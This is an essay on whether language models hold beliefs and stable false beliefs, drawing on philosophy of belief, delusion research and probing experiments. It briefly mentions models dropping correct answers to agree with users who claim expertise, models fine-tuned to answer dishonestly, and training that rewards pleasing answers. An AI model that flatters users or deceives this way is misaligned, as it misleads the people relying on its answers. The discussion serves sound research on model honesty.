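The first premise is undeniable, but researchers can reply that it doesn't matter. A misprinted timetable has no beliefs, yet it shows every reader the wrong departure time. Researchers can likewise check a model's claim against a reference, ask the question fifty times and object to the answers, whether or not the model believes what it asserts.

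The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. In the abstract for his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. Roughly, a system quasi-believes a claim if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes the claim. The term leaves open whether the belief is real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether it is. That is reasonable for questions about minds, but researchers can count errors without deciding this.

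This deflationary reply has a drawback, because beliefs help to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. If a neighbour says the shop shuts at five, you can expect him to repeat it when asked, and if he also believes it, you can expect him to leave work early when he needs milk. A list of a model's assertions helps to predict only what the model will repeat, and tests of entrenchment extend those predictions only to the questions researchers think of asking.

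Lies are also harder to distinguish from mistakes if a model lacks stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder point out that the MASK benchmark presupposes that models have beliefs researchers can elicit. A model that lacks such beliefs and changes its answer under pressure has contradicted itself but hasn't lied.

### Whether beliefs have to be stable

The second premise is plausible. If a man says on Monday that his bank is safe and on Tuesday that it isn't, and he has learned nothing in between, it is unclear what he believes. But the premise must be about changes that no evidence justifies, since people should change their minds when they get new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the standard Bayesian rule for doing so. After someone learns *E*, their confidence in a claim should equal their earlier confidence in it on the assumption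 that *E* is true. They also note that philosophers agree much more about how a person's beliefs should fit together at one time than about how they should relate over time, and they leave open whether a model's beliefs need any stability over time.

Human delusions are a good test of the premise because most psychiatrists call them beliefs, even though they are often inconsistent and patients often don't act on them. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed a century ago that patients who said they were kings or popes still did routine work in the hospital.

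Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argue that such patients can still believe what they say. On their view, a belief is a set of dispositions, and other conditions, such as a lack of motivation to act, can keep a patient from showing them. Lisa Bortolotti defends the same conclusion by comparing delusions with ordinary irrationality. People have superstitions that they ignore when convenient and prejudices that no evidence shifts. If inconsistency disqualified delusions as beliefs, it would disqualify many everyday beliefs too.

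Eric Schwitzgebel takes a middle position. He thinks believing something means matching a typical pattern of behaviour, thought and feeling. Someone who matches only part of the pattern is in an in-between state, and neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't believe it" describes her accurately.

Other philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs. Gregory Currie suggests that a deluded person imagines something and mistakes the imagining for a belief. Andy Egan proposes a state with some features of imagination and some of belief. Keith Frankish compares delusion to acceptance, which is a policy of using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. Someone can follow this policy without believing the claim.

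The second premise is too demanding if Bayne and Pacherie or Bortolotti are right. If Schwitzgebel is right, the argument's conclusion is too simple, because a model might partly match the pattern for a false belief. The accounts of Currie, Egan and Frankish are compatible with the premise but make it less important. Doctors have good reason to study and treat a delusion whether it is a belief or an imagining, and developers could make the same case for studying and correcting a persistent false assertion, whether or not the model believes it.

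*AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates "narrow" theories of belief, which leave out dispositions to have conscious experiences, from "wide" theories, which include them. A model without experiences could match all of Schwitzgebel's pattern on a narrow theory, but only part of it on a wide one. The paper finds that almost all the theories it surveys, including those based on internal representation, allow that language agents can have beliefs.

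The comparison with delusion is limited because a patient who says he is the pope still has thousands of stable beliefs, such as where the kitchen is and how to use a spoon. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, the philosopher Donald Davidson thought that isolated "beliefs" that did not cohere with others would not be beliefs at all. Delusions therefore show that one unstable belief can exist among many stable ones, but not that a system with no stable beliefs could have a false one. Whether the comparison applies to language models depends largely on how widespread their instability is.

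Inconsistency alone does not show that a system lacks beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm of coherence. That norm doesn't apply to a toaster, which is arational. A model that contradicts itself may also be arational, or it may have incoherent beliefs.

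### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

A more basic doubt is that language models are the wrong kind of system to have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a "bare-bones" language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because it fundamentally only predicts sequences. He meant only the model itself, not every system built around one. A chatbot that can search the web, for instance, can compare a claim with sources outside its training text.

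Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might similarly represent which statements are true because this helps it predict text. Their reply shows that such representations are possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether they exist.

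Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations. One example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. However, a probe could in principle compute the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. Researchers can test whether the model uses the board representation by editing the activations to change the colour of a square. If the model's next move changes to fit the edited board, the model was using the representation.

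Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. But most theories of belief also require dispositions to act. A model's main actions are its outputs, so these would have to be stable enough for goals and beliefs to be the best explanation of them. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence of this stability in the way models play games, but they call the data inconclusive.

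Hofweber and colleagues grant that models represent the world, but they point out that not every representation is a belief. A belief that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is defective if it is false, but imagining that you are the head chef isn't defective just because it is false. On this view, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states only need to improve its predictions, even if they represent the world falsely. However, fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and states that developers select for truthfulness can become beliefs.

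By this standard, whether a chatbot has beliefs depends on what its training rewarded. Training that rewards pleasing answers, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, would be a poor way to produce beliefs. Most chatbots receive a mixture of rewards, and it isn't clear from Hofweber and colleagues' account how much of that mixture must reward truthfulness for a chatbot to have beliefs.

### Four conditions for a belief

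Peter Hase and colleagues ran an early test of the third premise in 2021. They checked whether models gave the same verdict on paraphrases of a statement, and whether those verdicts were consistent with what the statement implied. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

Herrmann and Levinstein instead examine the model's internal representations. They propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet before researchers treat it as a belief. The last column applies these conditions to a model that gives 1880 instead of 1890 as the year the Forth Bridge opened.

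| Condition | Requirement | Test for the Forth Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about facts the model should know | A probe correctly classifies well-known dates |
| Coherence | It agrees across rewordings and logical combinations | "Opened in 1880" and "did not open in 1880" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects | A probe trained on cities and animals also works on bridges |
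| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing the representation changes the model's answer about the bridge's age |

Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a condition even for false belief because interpreters need some of a system's beliefs to be true as a starting point. A linguist learning an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining before discovering that they are wrong about something else. Similarly, a researcher can train a probe on uncontroversial facts and then apply it to the bridge. If the probe classifies "1880" as true, that suggests a false belief, but only if the probe still works on this new subject.

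Probes do very well on simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) got an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B with three different methods. But a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a set of probes on sentences containing "not". The probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

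Haller and colleagues tested the coherence condition by altering statements with typos, negations, translations into French and Spanish, and the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements for each kind of change, which matters because a probe trained only on normal sentences might fail on altered ones even if the model still separated true from false in some other way. In all four model families, the separation weakened as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Heavy typos could confuse a human reader too, but translation and odd word order leave the meaning intact.

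*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a larger failure in models trained to give wrong answers. A direction in the activations separated honest from dishonest cases almost perfectly on the original questions, but had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Here the researchers did not fit a new direction to the rewordings, so the models may have represented the difference in a way the old direction missed.

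Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far a model's representation of a fact moves when the wording, format, context or language changes. They first removed any shift that all the facts shared, and then divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type. If this ratio is *d*, the stability score is about

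1 / (1 + *d*).

A score of 0.5 means that a fact moves as far as the typical distance between two different facts. The average score for facts was 0.39 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which corresponds to a *d* of about 1.5, and 0.64 for the largest Llama model, which corresponds to about 0.6. But pairs of facts that were close together under one condition tended to be close under another, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.92 across the 16 models.

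Shi and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly and asked them again in ways they had not used to compute the stability scores. The model got 83.8% right for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. Stability may not have caused this difference, because easy facts may produce both stable representations and reliable answers. Larger models were often more accurate without being more stable.

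Rewording also changes models' answers, though less than these internal changes might suggest. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions cut the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the drop in accuracy indicates.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes performed close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed.

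In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) also found that the best layer for reading truth was earlier for factual statements than for reasoning problems, and that instructing the model to judge correctness changed how well probes transferred. A researcher looking for a false belief about the bridge would therefore have to choose a layer and a prompt, and the result might depend on those choices.

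Under the use condition, changing a model's activations along a direction that represents what it believes should change its answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one subject made models more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. In this study, the direction that best met the uniformity condition therefore did worse on use than the subject-specific directions, which lacked uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way, and so have beliefs in some sense without having one internal representation of truth.

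### What changes with the context

A statement can also keep its wording while the conversation around it changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise factual answers, including answers given after a user had said it was "opposite day". They then gave Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model's scripted replies praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described the model as a god.

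After this conversation, the probe's readings for questions about chakras reversed, so that false answers looked factual and true answers didn't. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its mind about chakras. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science fiction stories that the model presented openly as stories had much less effect. This evidence favours role-play over a lasting change of belief, but it also makes beliefs harder to find with a probe, which may track what the current role requires even after researchers have trained it to ignore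 one obvious kind of pretence.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant material could have a similar effect. They put 100 invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", before a true statement and asked 21 models whether the true one was correct. For statements about cities, the median model withdrew about half of its earlier correct judgements. When the added statements came from familiar fiction, such as the location of SpongeBob's home town, Bikini Bottom, it withdrew about a quarter.

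The paper also reports that fewer than 8% of the probes' judgements were withdrawn, but this figure is not comparable with the one for the models' answers. To test the probes, the researchers relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the classifier, without putting those statements in the model's context before the one being judged. The low figure therefore shows that the classifier was robust, but it is weak evidence that the models inwardly kept their beliefs, because it reveals little about how a model represents a fact in a changed context. The large drop in the models' answers also needs careful interpretation, because "neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal, and after 100 invented places a model might treat the next question as part of the same game.

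A later study defines stability in a way that is closer to the second premise. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief remains probable when you assume anything else that you don't reject. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. The graded stability of a belief *P* is

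γ(*P*) = (number of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other statements *x*).

Here *x* ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't reject, and *t* is the level of support that counts as belief. If there are 200 such statements and the probability of *P* stays above *t* for 150 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.75. Probes supply the probabilities, including those for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

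The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then compared beliefs that a model supported about equally and challenged each one three times. Less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36. The absolute scores depended heavily on how the researchers estimated the probabilities. The results suggest that stability is real and comes in degrees, but they don't establish how stable a given model's beliefs are. The scores also don't measure truth, since a false belief that held under every assumption would get a perfect score.

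Most of these experiments used small or fairly old models, and the strongest evidence against the third premise comes from newer ones. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three forms. In one, the model was told to act if the probability of an event was above a third. In another, missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the last, a bet won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. In all three, the model should act when the probability is above a third. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compared in detail, treated the three forms much more alike. For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

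The third premise is therefore too sweeping. Capable models are stable across many changes of framing, and even the older Gemma's answers about general science held steady while its answers about chakras reversed. The argument may still hold for particular claims, because a model can be stable about Paris but not about a minor bridge. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of these predictions and still deny that they are evidence of real belief.

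### Four possible holders of one false claim

The argument also assumes we know which system is supposed to have the belief. Suppose that in each of fifty new conversations, a model gives 1880 as the year the Forth Bridge opened, but changes its answer to 1890 as soon as a user objects. Whether this is a stable false belief depends on which system is supposed to hold it.

If the belief is in the model's weights, it is very stable, because conversations don't change the weights. A user who gets the model to say 1890 has corrected one answer but not the belief. However, the same weights produce both 1880 and, after an objection, 1890, so they may hold something more complicated than a belief in 1880. Schwitzgebel's in-between state is a reasonable description of it.

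The false belief might belong to a persona, the helpful assistant that the model usually plays. This character would change its mind when challenged, forget the conversation, and make the same mistake the next day. Researchers could test this by asking the model to answer as a railway historian, with no hint about the date. If the historian gives the correct date, 1890, every time, the error belongs more to the assistant than to the weights.

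It is disputed whether a character can believe anything. Keeling and Street (2026) describe "illusionists", who regard these characters as projections in the user's mind. Jonathan Birch has defended this view on the grounds that several models may produce a character's replies in one conversation. In ChatGPT's voice mode, for example, GPT-Live-1 and its background model might give conflicting answers about "seventeen", which would make it hard to say what the character believed.

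Chalmers favours treating the believer as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the fifty conversations contain fifty holders of the same false belief, and none of them is stubborn, because each gives it up at the first objection. The error would recur because the same model produces all fifty.

To test how much a conversation affects a model's answers, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This figure doesn't measure how much of the belief came from the conversation, because the variation itself may be small. If all the probabilities lay between 0.55 and 0.65, the reasoning would account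 for only a slight difference. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also helped predict those given after another, so the weights contributed too. For the bridge, the model gives 1880 every time, which leaves almost no variation for the conversation to explain.

A person and a chatbot might hold a false belief together. Suppose a user copies "1880" into a draft guidebook without objecting, and the chatbot later reads the draft and relies on it. The claim persists in their shared work, even if the chatbot would drop it when challenged. If the user objects, the pair never forms the belief. To show that the pair shares the belief, researchers would have to ask what the user thinks, since a transcript may show only that the user stopped arguing.

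### Which measurements change their meaning

Some measurements do not depend on what is said to hold the belief. The bridge opened in 1890, so the claim that it opened in 1880 is false in every case. Raters can still agree on whether the chatbot said "1880" after an objection, and their kappa does not change. The number of new conversations in which the claim appears also stays the same, although these may reflect one lasting belief or many short ones.

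| Result | If the weights hold the belief | If each conversation holds its own |
|---|---|---|
| "1880" in all 50 new conversations | One very persistent belief | Fifty believers with the same error |
| "1880" in 7 of 10 new conversations | One belief of moderate strength | Seven believers in 1880 and three with other views |
| "1890" after an objection | The context has overridden the belief | The believer has changed its mind |
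| "1880" in one conversation and the right age in another | An inconsistency | A disagreement between two believers |

The meaning of confidence depends the most on whether all conversations share one believer. Agreement across new conversations measures the strength of a belief only if they do. If each conversation has its own believer, the seven out of ten that answer 1880 might each be completely certain, so the probability the model assigns to its answer within one conversation is a better guide to confidence.

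If a belief belongs to the conversation, resistance to correction directly measures stubbornness. If it belongs to the model's weights, resistance measures how easily the context can override a belief that will return in the next chat. A persona is a mixed case, because the same character accepts the correction each time and then repeats the mistake in the next chat.

Researchers usually test entrenchment by asking related questions in new conversations, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This works well for beliefs attributed to the model's weights. To test consistency within a single conversation, they have to ask for the bridge's opening year and its age in the same chat. The model can then calculate the age from the year it has just given, so a matching answer is weaker evidence that the claim shaped its reasoning from the start. Researchers can ask the questions both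 ways and report the results separately, so that they don't have to decide before collecting data whether to attribute beliefs to the weights or to a single conversation.
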